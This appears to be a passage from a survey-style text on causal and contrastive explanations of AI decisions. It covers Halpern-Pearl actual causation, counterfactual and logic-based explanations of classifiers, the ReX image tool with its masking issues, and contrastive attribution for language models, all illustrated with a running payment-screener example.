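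Halpern and Pearl also grade partial explanations by their "goodness", the probability that a statement is a sufficient cause given that it is true. Suppose half of payments are large and 2% have a foreign address, independently of each other and of the account's age. The account's age is then a cause in about 98% of the payments from new accounts that the screener holds. "The account was new" would score 0.98 as a partial explanation, although it omits the address. The score depends on how often each case occurs, but this evaluator's error occurs only in rare cases.

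### Two kinds of contrast

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) extends these definitions to contrastive questions and distinguishes "why P rather than Q?" from "why P here but Q there?"

The question "Why P rather than Q?" is about one situation, and the foil Q is hypothetical. The answer picks out variables whose actual values are part of a cause of P, and contrasts them with the different values that would be part of a cause of Q in some hypothetical situation. In Miller's example, a program labels a picture "bee" rather than "fly" because the insect has a stinger and four wings, whereas a fly would have no stinger and two wings. Both insects have six legs, so the answer leaves out the legs. This is Miller's formal version of the Difference Condition. Lipton's wording lacks a comparison when there is only one case, and the hypothetical situation provides it.

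For the screener, the definition selects the same inputs as Lipton's condition. It also gives a formal reason why only D explains "review rather than blocked". C cannot explain it because its opposite value, a domestic address, could never help to cause a block, and the opposite values of A and B could not either.

The question "Why P here but Q there?" compares two situations that both occurred. They can be two inputs to one system, or two versions of the system. When the versions differ, the answer can include a changed equation as well as changed values. Suppose last year's screener held only large payments from new accounts. A small foreign payment from an old account would have passed then but goes to review now. The payment's details are the same, so the explanation is that the equation for H changed from A ∧ B to C ∨ (A ∧ B).

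Miller's definition also covers two versions that give the same output, so it could help an evaluator whose wrong rule predicted the right result. An explainer could treat the evaluator's understanding of the screener as one model and the actual screener as the other. Both models hold the payment, so the evaluator has no surprising result to ask about, but the difference between the two models' equations for H is the evaluator's mistake. In practice, someone has to write the evaluator's understanding down as equations before software can compare the two.

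### The choice of variables

Two models of the same system can give different causes for the same output. Suppose three banks program the same rule differently. The first program always checks both conditions. The second checks the address first and, if it is foreign, holds the payment without checking anything else. The third checks the account and the sum first, and checks the address only if those don't already require a hold. All three programs give the same output for every possible payment.

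The model of the second program includes a variable R for "the check on account and sum triggered a hold". R is 0 for this payment because the software never ran that check. The 2015 definition allows R to stay frozen at 0, and then changing the address alone releases the payment. C is therefore a cause by itself, and A and B are not parts of any cause. For the third program, the frozen variable is "the address check triggered a hold", and the result is reversed.

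| How the software applies the rule | Causes of the hold (2015 version) |
| --- | --- |
| Evaluates both conditions | {A, C} and {B, C} |
| Address first, stops if foreign | C |
| Account and sum first, stops if new and large | A, and also B |

The last two programs have the same structure as a standard example in this literature. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would otherwise have shattered it a moment later. In a model with variables only for the two throws, the throws are interchangeable. If the model also has variables for whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not, under both the 2005 and the 2015 versions.

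Freezing a variable also solves Alice's case. Alice never had a credit check, so she did not fail one. If we freeze "failed a credit check" at "no", changing her gender gets her the loan but changing her credit does not, so her gender was the cause. Halpern and Pass point out that the same technique can separate legitimate from illegitimate influences. If gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through a prejudice about reliability, an auditor can freeze one and test the other.

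Halpern and Pearl see the dependence on variables as a strength because it focuses debate on which model better represents what people care about. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, add that the equations can be viewed as describing objective features of the world. This is an advantage for software, where a tester can check an equation by intervening and running the program. Choosing variables is harder for a neural network, which could be modelled in terms of pixels or words, internal activations, or concepts that people recognise.

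More detail does not always help an evaluator. In the third bank, "the new account and the large sum caused the hold" is the correct answer, but it would only strengthen the evaluator's false belief. An engineer tracing a fault needs the detailed model, while someone who wants to predict outputs may do better with one that contains only the inputs and the output.

### What is normal

People's judgements about causes also depend on what they consider normal. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has changed their mind and never adds the poison. Most people would not say that the antidote caused the victim to survive. Under the 2005 version, the antidote is a cause, because survival would have depended on it if there had been poison. Under the 2015 version, it is part of a cause, together with the absence of poison.

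Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, describes this kind of problem as a serious defect of the definition and repairs it by adding a theory of what normally happens. Halpern and Hitchcock later developed a version in which a test counts only if the imagined situation is at least as normal as the actual one. Imagining that the coffee was poisoned fails this condition, so the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

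This makes explanations sound more natural, but it could hide what an evaluator needs to learn. Suppose a small domestic payment from an old account passes. The domestic address is a but-for cause, since a foreign one would have led to a hold. But if only 2% of payments are foreign, the imagined foreign payment is less normal than the real one, so the normality rule would remove the address from the list of causes. Evaluators looking for unexpected behaviour should be cautious about filtering out unusual situations, even though the filter suits everyday explanations.

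### Rival definitions

Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove any definition of causality right, and judges definitions by how well they handle examples. Some clearly count against the 2005 version. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. The 17 voters are causes of A's victory and the other two are not. But if a third candidate runs and gets no votes, the 2005 version counts B's two voters as causes of A's victory, because their votes would have mattered if enough of A's supporters had switched to the third candidate. The 2015 version avoids this. The same problem could arise with an AI classifier if its developers added an output label that the classifier never used.

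Other researchers define causes in terms of sufficiency. In the NESS test, which comes from legal theory, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. In the payment example, C is sufficient alone, and A and B are both necessary elements of the sufficient set {A, B}. All three are causes, as in the 2005 version, but the test also shows how each one contributed. Halpern gives conditions under which a version of this test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition. These conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl considered.

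The philosopher Sander Beckers has developed several alternatives. According to Urbaniak and colleagues, Beckers and Vennekens built a definition in 2018 from two ideas, that a cause produces its effect and that the effect depends on it. In 2021 Beckers based actual causation on sufficient sets, as in the NESS test, and in 2025 he extended it to models whose equations do not fully determine the outcome. Sufficient sets suit the evaluator in the screener example, who is mistaken about what is enough for a hold. The extension is relevant to language models that sample their words at random.

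### Finding causes in larger systems

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the 2015 version is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer, which consists of a new value for the variable and a set of other variables to hold fixed, but no known method finds one quickly in every model. Deciding whether several variables together form a cause is harder, because it also requires showing that no smaller set would do. The 2005 version is harder still. The number of sets to consider doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables allow about a million sets and 100 variables about 10³⁰.

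Exact methods have therefore been limited to small systems. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, report that existing solvers handle only yes/no variables, need the system's full equations and typically return only the shortest cause. They propose an approximate search that needs no equations. It requires a way to check whether an intervention cancels the outcome, which can be done by running the system itself, and a rule of thumb for judging how close an intervention came to cancelling it.

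On the screener, the search would first change one input at a time. No single change releases the payment, but changing A, B or C removes one of the two routes to a hold, and changing D removes neither. A heuristic that counts the remaining routes would therefore keep A, B and C for the next round. The search would then change these inputs in pairs, find that changing {A, C} or {B, C} releases the payment, and skip any larger set containing either pair. The user sets how many candidates to keep each round, trading accuracy for speed.

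Reyd and colleagues tested the method on a yes/no system of varying size, on versions with more values or random behaviour, and on small random models. The method approximated the full set of causes, and two additional algorithms improved it in most cases. One uses the structure of the causal graph to break the problem into smaller ones, and the other reduces computation when a system behaves randomly. The main limitation is that someone must design the heuristic for each kind of system. In a poorly understood system, it is hard to know what "close to cancelling the outcome" looks like.

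Urbaniak and colleagues give each factor a graded score by taking a weighted average over many sets of frozen variables, rather than asking whether any set reveals a dependence. They estimate this average by random sampling. Each sample checks whether the outcome persists when the factor keeps its value and whether it changes when the factor changes. In their tests, exact enumeration ran out of time at 17 variables, while sampling handled somewhere between 73 and 145 variables within an hour on inexpensive hardware. At 89 variables, sampling identified the right causes 85% of the time. They also applied the method to a deployed property-valuation model trained on millions of data points.

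In Alice's case, their method correctly ranks gender above credit, but only when it freezes variables. SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, divides the responsibility roughly evenly between the two. The new method needs a trained probabilistic model of how the variables cause one another, and its accuracy depends on that model's accuracy. The researchers also warn that if a dependence shows up in only a few rare sets, averaging can hide it or sampling can miss it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the exact score is positive whenever a factor is an actual cause, but this guarantee doesn't extend to scores estimated from a finite sample. This limitation matters to evaluators because the rare dependences are often the ones worth finding.

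### Causes without a causal model

Halpern and Pass remove the need for structural equations. In their definition, A is a cause of B if both are true, A is minimal, and there is some other true statement C such that, if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. Here the letters stand for any statements, not for the screener's inputs. C takes the place of the frozen variables. When the statements are restricted to plain combinations of variable values, the definition gives the same causes as the 2015 version. It also applies to any other framework that can determine what would have happened, and it can handle causes that involve beliefs or that join statements with "or".

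One consequence is that background facts may change along with the cause, which philosophers call backtracking. Suppose nearly all the bank's customers with foreign addresses have new accounts, while most of the others have old ones. Someone might then reason that if this customer's address had been domestic, the account would probably have been old too, and the payment would have passed. This reasoning makes the foreign address a cause by itself, but because of a pattern among the bank's customers rather than how the screener works. A tester can block it by including the background facts in C.

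Halpern and Pass also expose a weakness in the older definitions that matters for AI systems with complicated inputs. Bob is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code, but he doesn't know the code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. Under the 2015 version, his running away is still a cause of the explosion, because he could have prevented it by entering the right code.

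A word in a prompt to a language model is similar, because thousands of other words could replace it. If just one bizarre replacement changes the answer, the original word counts as a cause. If C is suitably restricted, the definition from Halpern and Pass depends instead on what would have happened in the closest alternative situation, so Bob's running away is a cause only if he would otherwise have entered the right code. Someone still has to decide which alternative is closest. Halpern and Pass concede that with a one-digit code the older answer is arguably better.

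## Computing explanations of a classifier's decision

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels, as the payment screener does with "pass", "review" and "blocked". Explaining a decision based on tens of thousands of pixels requires software. One approach searches for a changed input that produces the foil. Another uses logic to find which inputs guarantee the output and which could change it. ReX, a tool for images, hides parts of a picture and records which visible parts are enough to keep the label.

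### Searching for the nearest changed input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. Someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 might learn that £45,000 would have been enough. To find such a statement, a program looks for a changed input x′ that stays close to the original input x and gets the output y′, which is the foil:

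min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the classifier, the squared term is the prediction error, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets how heavily the error counts. The program finds the best x′, raises λ, and repeats until f(x′) is close enough to y′. This resembles training a neural network, except that the program adjusts the input instead of the network's weights.

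Much depends on the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by how much that feature usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance between the feature's values and their median. Adding up absolute changes tends to produce explanations that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to read.

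The researchers showed that a worse distance measure can give unrealistic answers. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each of five students an average prediction. With a plain squared distance, the answers included races of 0.3 and −1.0, although the data used only 0 for white and 1 for black. The researchers then forced race to be 0 or 1, ran the search once for each value and kept the nearer result. The answers then included grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to about 4, because the distance counted a change of one grade point the same as a change of one exam point.

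Using the weighted distance removed these absurd results. It left grade-point averages unchanged and suggested exam scores between 32.4 and 35.8. For the two black students, the suggested changes also included changing their race to white, which revealed that the network used race. For the three white students, only the exam score changed, so an auditor who read only their results would not have discovered this.

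The weighting can fail on the input that matters most. If only 2% of the screener's payments have a foreign address, the median absolute deviation of that field is zero, and the formula divides by zero. Someone then has to choose a weight by hand. If they give rarely varying fields a large weight, the search will not change the address when changing other fields would also change the decision.

The search can also have several equally good answers. Wachter and colleagues start it from different random points, which can lead to different answers, and recommend offering people several. The payment in the running example has a new account (A), a large sum (B), a foreign address (C) and no complaint (D). The nearest inputs that pass have a domestic address and either an older account or a smaller sum. Either answer would surprise the evaluator, who expects an older account or a smaller sum to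 be enough on its own. But the evaluator must know that the program looked for the smallest change, or they may think the change of address is unnecessary.

### Changes that could not happen

A changed input can be impossible even when each value looks reasonable on its own. In a second example, where a model predicted diabetes risk from eight measurements, Wachter and colleagues kept every value within the range seen in the training data. This rules out a negative age, but the search can still make a woman much younger without changing her number of pregnancies.

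The researchers accept that their method treats the variables as independent. They reply that these explanations can help people spot errors in their own records, and that it is sensible to model such errors as independent. They also say that accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to the public. Such models might help experts, for example when choosing a treatment, but the researchers wanted to show how far a method can go without a causal model.

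Later methods let users rule out impossible changes. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool in which users write what they know as linear constraints, such as "age cannot decrease". The tool finds changed inputs that satisfy the constraints and produce the foil. It also accepts partly specified cases, so an evaluator could describe a small payment from an old account and leave the address open. Assuming no complaint, the tool would return "pass" for a domestic address and "review" for a foreign one, so the evaluator would see the mistake directly.

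REASONX works on decision trees, which reach an output through a series of tests on the inputs. For other classifiers, it needs a tree that closely imitates the original, as State and colleagues acknowledge. High average accuracy would not be enough for this evaluator, whose mistaken rule is itself a small decision tree that makes the same hold-or-pass decision as the screener on at least 98% of payments. If REASONX used that tree in place of the screener, its explanations would reflect the evaluator's mistake.

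### Minimal sufficient and minimal changing sets

Logical methods consider all possible inputs instead of searching for one. Suppose a classifier f gives the output c for an input v:

- A set of features is **sufficient** if every possible input that matches v on those features also gets the output c.
- A set of features is **changing** if some possible input matches v on all the other features but gets a different output.

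Such a set is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the field's usual names, "abductive explanation" for a minimal sufficient set and "contrastive explanation" for a minimal changing set.

The minimal sufficient sets for the decision to hold back the payment are {C} and {A, B}. The minimal changing sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are also the actual causes under Halpern's 2015 definition. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows that changing sets and actual causes are the same in models where independent inputs feed directly into one output.

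The two lists determine each other. A hitting set of a collection shares at least one member with every set in the collection. Each minimal sufficient set is a minimal hitting set of the minimal changing sets, and vice versa. For example, a set that hits both {C} and {A, B} needs C and either A or B, which gives {A, C} and {B, C}. The duality holds because every changing set must share a member with every sufficient set. Otherwise, someone could change the output by altering only the changing set, even though the untouched sufficient set guaranteed that the output stayed the same. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes this duality as a consequence of an older result about diagnosing faults, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces it to work by Reiter.

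The duality gives a way to list every set of both kinds. On the screener, a program could proceed like this:

1. It asks whether the empty set is sufficient for a hold. It isn't, so changing all the inputs can release the payment. The program drops unnecessary inputs from that full set until it reaches {B, C}, the first changing set.
2. It tries {B}, which hits {B, C}. A large sum is not sufficient alone, so the remaining inputs can release the payment. Dropping the complaint field leaves {A, C}.
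3. It tries {C}, which hits both changing sets. A foreign address is sufficient, so the program records {C}.
4. It tries {A, B}, the only other minimal hitting set. This is also sufficient, and no candidates remain.

At each step, a logic solver checks whether any possible payment would be a counterexample.

Both sufficient sets are true explanations of the hold, but only {C} exposes the evaluator's error, because under their rule a foreign address cannot cause a hold. Software that returns a single explanation might return {A, B}, which repeats what the evaluator already believes and leaves the error in place.

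Choosing the set with the fewest members would select {C}, but only by luck. A colleague who thought that foreign addresses were the only reason for a hold would also get {C}, which would confirm their mistake.

Changing sets are more reliable here. Under the evaluator's rule, changing A alone or B alone would release the payment, so the evaluator would expect the changing sets to be {A} and {B}. Both of the actual changing sets include the address, so either one would contradict the evaluator's belief.

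An evaluator learns even more from the complete lists. They show that the screener holds every payment with a foreign address and every large payment from a new account, and that it passes domestic payments that are either large or from a new account, but not both. This settles the decision for seven of the eight combinations of A, B and C. Only the small domestic payment from an old account is left open, so two rules remain possible, compared with 128 after seeing the output alone.

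Logical methods can also take a foil into account. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that one can easily restrict changing sets to those that lead to a particular label. For the screener, the foil "pass" gives {A, C} and {B, C}, and the foil "blocked" gives {D}.

These guarantees are hard to obtain. The program needs the classifier as an explicit set of formulas, and Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a set is minimal and sufficient is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They add that practical methods usually assume a simple structure, which image classifiers lack. "Every possible input" includes combinations that never occur. An impossible payment can count as a counterexample to a sufficient set, or be the only evidence for a changing set.

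### Finding sufficient pixels with ReX

ReX gives up the guarantee over all inputs in order to handle images. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original label when a fixed value replaces all the others. The replacement is called masking. ReX needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on systems whose internals are secret. It proceeds in four stages:

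1. **Partition.** ReX divides the image at random into four rectangles.
2. **Mask.** It tests every combination of visible and masked rectangles, apart from the fully masked image. There are 15, but one is the original image, so this takes 14 new queries.
3. **Rank.** It scores each rectangle by its responsibility for the label, divides the promising ones into four again, and continues until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all four score the same. It repeats the process from 20 random partitions by default and averages the scores.
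4. **Extract.** It starts from a fully masked image and reveals pixels from the highest score down, stopping when the original label returns.

If two rectangles are enough only together, ReX keeps one fully visible while it divides the other, then swaps them.

A part's responsibility here depends on the size of the smallest sufficient set that contains it. In an example from *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is sufficient by itself scores 1, and a part whose smallest sufficient set has five parts scores 1/5. On the screener, the foreign address would score 1, and the new account and large sum would score 1/2 each. Chockler and Halpern's older measure gave all three 1/2, so an evaluator couldn't see from it that the address is sufficient by itself.

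An exact search would have to consider every subset of pixels, which is impossible for images of ordinary size. Chockler and colleagues prove that ReX needs at most on the order of 2ˢnN calls to the classifier, where s is the number of pieces in each partition, n the number of pixels and N the number of starting partitions. With s fixed at four, this limit grows in proportion to the size of the image. In their tests, ReX took about six seconds per image. Grad-CAM, a widely used method that reads the network's internals, took about four seconds, including the time needed to extract a sufficient set from its output.

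The sets were small for two of the three classifiers tested, averaging about 3% to 4% of the image. For the third, a vision transformer, they averaged 14% to 22%. ReX found smaller sets than eight other tools, although most of those tools only rank pixels and are not designed to find a minimal set. In another test, the researchers covered part of each image with a patch that left the label unchanged. For one classifier, about 97% of the pixels ReX selected lay outside the patch, as they should if the patch contributed little to the label.

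Many images have more than one sufficient set. A photograph of a starfish had four, in separate places. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough for the label "bus", and so was the front tyre with a very small piece of the rear one.

This affects a standard test of heat maps, which deletes the highest-ranked pixels first and scores a map higher the faster the classifier's confidence falls. If the starfish photograph loses one sufficient patch, three remain and confidence stays high. Chockler and colleagues therefore argue that a slow decline reflects the image and the classifier more than the quality of the explanation. The erasure test on the payment screener had the same problem, because removing the foreign address left the other sufficient reason for a hold in place.

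ReX's map of scores preserves the alternatives, but its extraction stage returns only the highest-ranked set unless the user asks for more. An evaluator shown only the rear tyre could wrongly conclude that the classifier would not recognise the bus if most of that tyre were hidden.

### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets of pixels

Kelly and Chockler extended ReX to find more kinds of set. The table applies their definitions to the screener, using "no" as the masking value and "held back" as the label.

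| Kind of set | Requirement | For the held payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficient | Keeps the label when everything else is masked | {C} or {A, B} |
| Necessary | Changes the label when it alone is masked | {A, C} or {B, C} |
| Complete | Does both | {A, C} or {B, C} |

Image classifiers also output a confidence score. A 1-complete set is a complete set that gives the same confidence score as the original image. Across three classifiers and three collections of images, sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, while 1-complete sets averaged about 53%.

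The difference matters because a sufficient set can produce the label with very low confidence. One classifier labelled a photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.60. A small sufficient set produced the same label with a confidence of only 0.04, while a 1-complete set covered 82% of the image. An evaluator who sees only the small set learns what is enough for the label to rank first, but not what made the classifier confident.

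The classifier's label for what remains after masking a complete set can also be informative. When the researchers masked the complete set for a colobus monkey, the classifier changed its answer to guenon, another kind of monkey, which suggested that it used the muzzle to tell the two apart. The classifier had wrongly labelled another image "ox", and when the complete set was masked, it labelled the remainder "moped".

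ReX's sufficient sets are weaker than logical ones because they can be sufficient only while the rest of the image is masked. In one case, a few pixels from a photograph of a ladybird were enough for the label "ladybug". Revealing at most 20 more pixels changed the label to a young newt, and revealing the whole photograph changed it back. Kelly and Chockler conclude that image classifiers are not monotonic, meaning that adding more of the original image can remove the original label.

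The duality between sufficient and necessary sets can also fail. Kelly and Chockler prove that a logical sufficient set always overlaps with every necessary set, but when a classifier is not monotonic, a set that is sufficient against only one mask may not overlap with all of them. They define a stricter version of sufficiency that must hold under many maskings, and prove that it matches the logical definition when the maskings cover all possible inputs. Their software approximates this version because computing it exactly is as hard as the logical problem.

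### The masking problem

Software that hides a pixel has to put another value in its place. No pixel value means "nothing here", so the classifier still receives the replacement as input, and the explanation can depend on which value is used.

The value used to mask fields can change the explanation, even when the screener and the payment stay the same. Suppose the software explains "review" by masking fields with "no". Keeping only the real value of C, the foreign address, gives "review", so {C} is a sufficient set, and {A, B} is another. If the software masks fields with "yes" instead, masking everything gives "blocked", because the masked payment includes a complaint. Keeping only the real value of D, the lack of a complaint, restores "review". {D} is now the only minimal sufficient set, so the explanation no longer includes the foreign address.

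Masking parts of an image also creates pictures unlike anything in the training data. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, concede that this is true of virtually every image ReX produces. But they reply that classifiers still label these images sensibly, and that earlier studies found the pixels ReX selects almost always fall inside or overlap a human-drawn outline of the object. They also suggest that the size of the sufficient set shows how well a classifier handles such images.

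Tests of 15 classifiers on 1,000 images support treating the size of a sufficient set as a property of the classifier. The average size ranged from 5% of the image for one modern network to 25% for an older one. On the 500 images with known labels, all 15 classifiers had larger sets on average when they assigned the wrong label. But neither these results nor the overlap with outlines shows that another masking value would produce the same pixels.

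A test on brain scans suggests that it may not. Navaratnarajah, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *3D ReX*, adapted the method to three-dimensional images. Cutting a scan along all three axes would create eight blocks and up to 256 combinations to test, so their version cuts along two randomly chosen axes and gets four blocks. They applied it to a classifier that distinguished stroke patients from healthy people with 97% accuracy, and compared three ways of masking:

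- A value of zero gave explanations close to or overlapping the damaged area of the brain.
- Patches from a healthy person's scan gave explanations in a different area, away from the damage.
- The average brightness of stroke patients' scans gave nothing interpretable.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that the disagreement is useful, because the healthy patches may have revealed that the classifier relies on a complex set of regions. They say this must be confirmed in larger tests, which they have not yet done.

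Explanations may also lie away from the damage because the classifier learned differences between scan collections. The stroke scans came from one collection and the healthy scans from another. The researchers aligned all the scans to a common template to reduce this risk, but alignment does not remove differences in scanners or image quality. An evaluator who saw only the zero-masked explanation would have no reason to investigate this possibility.

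Chockler and colleagues also answer the objection that masking pixels separately ignores the dependence between neighbouring pixels that show the same object. They treat pixels as correlated but causally independent, because covering part of a photograph doesn't alter the pixels that remain visible, and a picture with something in front of the object is still a valid picture. This justifies changing pixels separately, but it doesn't settle which values should replace them.

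### Realistic and unrealistic changes to images

Masking is a poor way to explain why a classifier labelled a scan healthy, because there may be no tumour to hide. An evaluator needs to know what would have made the classifier report a tumour. Most methods use a second AI model to generate a realistic scan with the other label. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) objects that this uses one opaque model to explain another, so a change in the picture might reflect how the generator works rather than how the classifier decides.

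Their alternative uses explanations of the classifier's decisions to choose its changes. Given a scan labelled "healthy", the program finds the most similar scan labelled "tumour" and retrieves the pixels that ReX identified as the explanation for that label. It then selects a small area of the healthy scan and moves the pixel values there step by step towards those of the retrieved pixels, checking the label after each step. If the label doesn't change, the program tries a larger area.

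The researchers tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative. Using complete explanations, the method changed the label for 85% of the brain scans within a fixed limit on visual difference, and for 67% of the skin images within a looser limit. The generative methods succeeded more often on skin images when larger changes were allowed, but some of their outputs appeared to show a completely different lesion. One method also produced images that closely resembled each other.

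The resulting changes may not look like a disease. The researchers reply that an audit should reveal what the classifier does, so the auditor should know if a small change with no medical meaning produces a diagnosis. This is a good answer for someone testing a classifier's limits, but a weaker one for someone deciding whether the classifier is safe to use, who also needs to know whether it could ever receive such an image. The method also requires a varied set of positive images, and the researchers have not yet tested whether clinicians find the results useful.

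### Concepts in place of pixels

A few scattered pixels may be enough to determine a classifier's decision but mean nothing to a person. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) applies sufficient and changing sets to concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same mathematical space, to find a direction for each concept. A learned mapping connects that space to the classifier's internal representation.

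The software can then erase a concept from the classifier's representation of an image and see whether the label changes. The label stays the same if the software erases every concept outside a minimal sufficient set, and changes if it erases only the concepts in a minimal changing set. For example, "harbour" alone was sufficient for some images labelled "ship", and "forest" alone for some labelled "deer". This could surprise an evaluator who assumed the classifier relied on the ship or the animal.

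The researchers listed the sets using the duality described above and simpler searches. They assume that restoring an erased concept never removes the original label, so they can test each set with one check instead of an enormous number. Kelly and Chockler found that image classifiers lack this monotonicity at the level of pixels. Canizales and colleagues report evidence that it holds for concepts in the classifiers they studied. Where it fails, a set that passes the single check may not be sufficient.

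Erasure has a version of the masking problem, since removing one concept can alter the strength of others, and the three erasure techniques the researchers compared produced different numbers of explanations. Some of the most common explanations were strange, such as the single concepts "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images labelled "annual crop". Such results could mean that the classifier relies on irrelevant features, or that the mapping to CLIP is inaccurate. The researchers raise the second possibility when discussing why some classifiers produced more implausible explanations than others.

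The method also finds too many explanations for anyone to read, often hundreds or thousands for one image. The researchers therefore explain groups of images that share a behaviour, such as all the trucks that a classifier gets wrong, and rank explanations by how many of those images they fit. In most of the groups they studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every image, so they conclude that people need to examine only a small subset.

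That ranking is reasonable for someone who wants to know how a classifier usually works, but an evaluator may need the explanations it puts last. Suppose a bank ranked the screener's sufficient sets by how many held payments each one fits. If a quarter of all payments were large ones from new accounts and 2% had foreign addresses, {A, B} would fit more than nine in ten held payments. {C}, the set that reveals the evaluator's mistake, would fit fewer than one in ten.

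## Explaining a language model's answer

A classifier picks from a short list of labels, but a language model builds its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of entries. It then converts the scores into probabilities. Asking why the model chose a token, without naming a foil, therefore means asking why it chose that token over every other one in the vocabulary.

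Naming a foil makes the question much smaller. If ℓ is a token's score, the model's probability for token t is exp(ℓₜ) divided by the sum of exp(ℓ) over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the probability of the actual token t by that of the foil f cancels the sum:

ln(pₜ / p_f) = ℓₜ − ℓ_f

The explanation then has to account for a single number, the actual token's score minus the foil's. A difference of 1 makes the actual token about 2.7 times as likely as the foil, and a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. If the model draws its words at random, the difference explains the relative odds of the two tokens but not why the model drew one rather than the other, as Lewis's point about random processes implies.

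### Attribution with a foil

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this idea to feature attribution. In one of their examples, GPT-2 continued the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That word matters because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" have the same ending, so "from" doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than either of them.

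Their erasure method blanks out one input token at a time and measures how much of the actual token's lead over the foil disappears. If q is the model's score, x the full input and x₋ᵢ the input without token i, then the contrastive score of token i is:

S\*(i) = [q(t | x) − q(t | x₋ᵢ)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x₋ᵢ)]

The first bracket is the ordinary erasure score, and the second subtracts the token's effect on the foil. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern Yin and Neubig describe.

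| Word erased | Score of "barking" | Score of "crying" | Score of "walking" | Ordinary attribution | Rather than "crying" | Rather than "walking" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 9 | 6 | 7 | | | |
| from | 4 | 1 | 2 | **5** | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | **3** | 1 |
| stop | 8 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 0 | **2** |

Erasing "from" lowers the scores of all three verbs equally, so "from" contributes nothing in either contrastive column, just as Lipton's Difference Condition excludes shared causes. "Dog" explains why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying". "Stop" explains most of the model's preference for "barking" over "walking", since people more often want a dog to stop barking than to stop walking.

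Erasure requires a separate run of the model for every token. A cheaper approximation uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the score difference changes as the numbers representing a token change slightly:

g\*(i) = ∇ᵢ [q(t | x) − q(f | x)]

Adding up the absolute values of g\*(i) gives the size of a token's influence. Multiplying g\*(i) by the numbers that represent the token and adding up the results also shows whether the token pushed the model towards the actual word or the foil.

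Yin and Neubig tested the methods on pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". Contrastive scores generally ranked such words higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always do better than random numbers. This is encouraging, but the test measures agreement with what a grammarian expects, so a faithful explanation would score poorly if the model reached the right word in some unexpected way.

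They also tested whether the explanations help people predict the model's choice. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a sentence and two candidate words, and guessed which one GPT-2 favoured. The researchers chose the sentences so that GPT-2's choice matched the original text in half of them.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when the model was wrong | Rated useful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
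| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrastive versions did slightly better than the ordinary ones. Each row covers 800 guesses, so the gains amount to 13 and 12 extra correct answers. Yin and Neubig report both gains as significant in an analysis that accounts for differences between participants and between word pairs. Without that adjustment, chance could easily produce gaps this small.

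When the model was wrong, even people who saw contrastive explanations guessed its answer only slightly better than chance, and these are the cases an evaluator most needs to anticipate. Participants were 18 percentage points more likely to call contrastive erasure useful than ordinary erasure, although it improved their accuracy by only 1.5 points. They saw an explanation of the same prediction they were guessing, so the study doesn't show whether they learned anything they could apply to new sentences.

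Choosing a foil doesn't solve the problem of backup causes. If a language model followed the payment screener's rule, contrastive erasure could still give the foreign address a score near zero, because the other sufficient reason for a hold would remain.

### Tracing mistakes on real tasks

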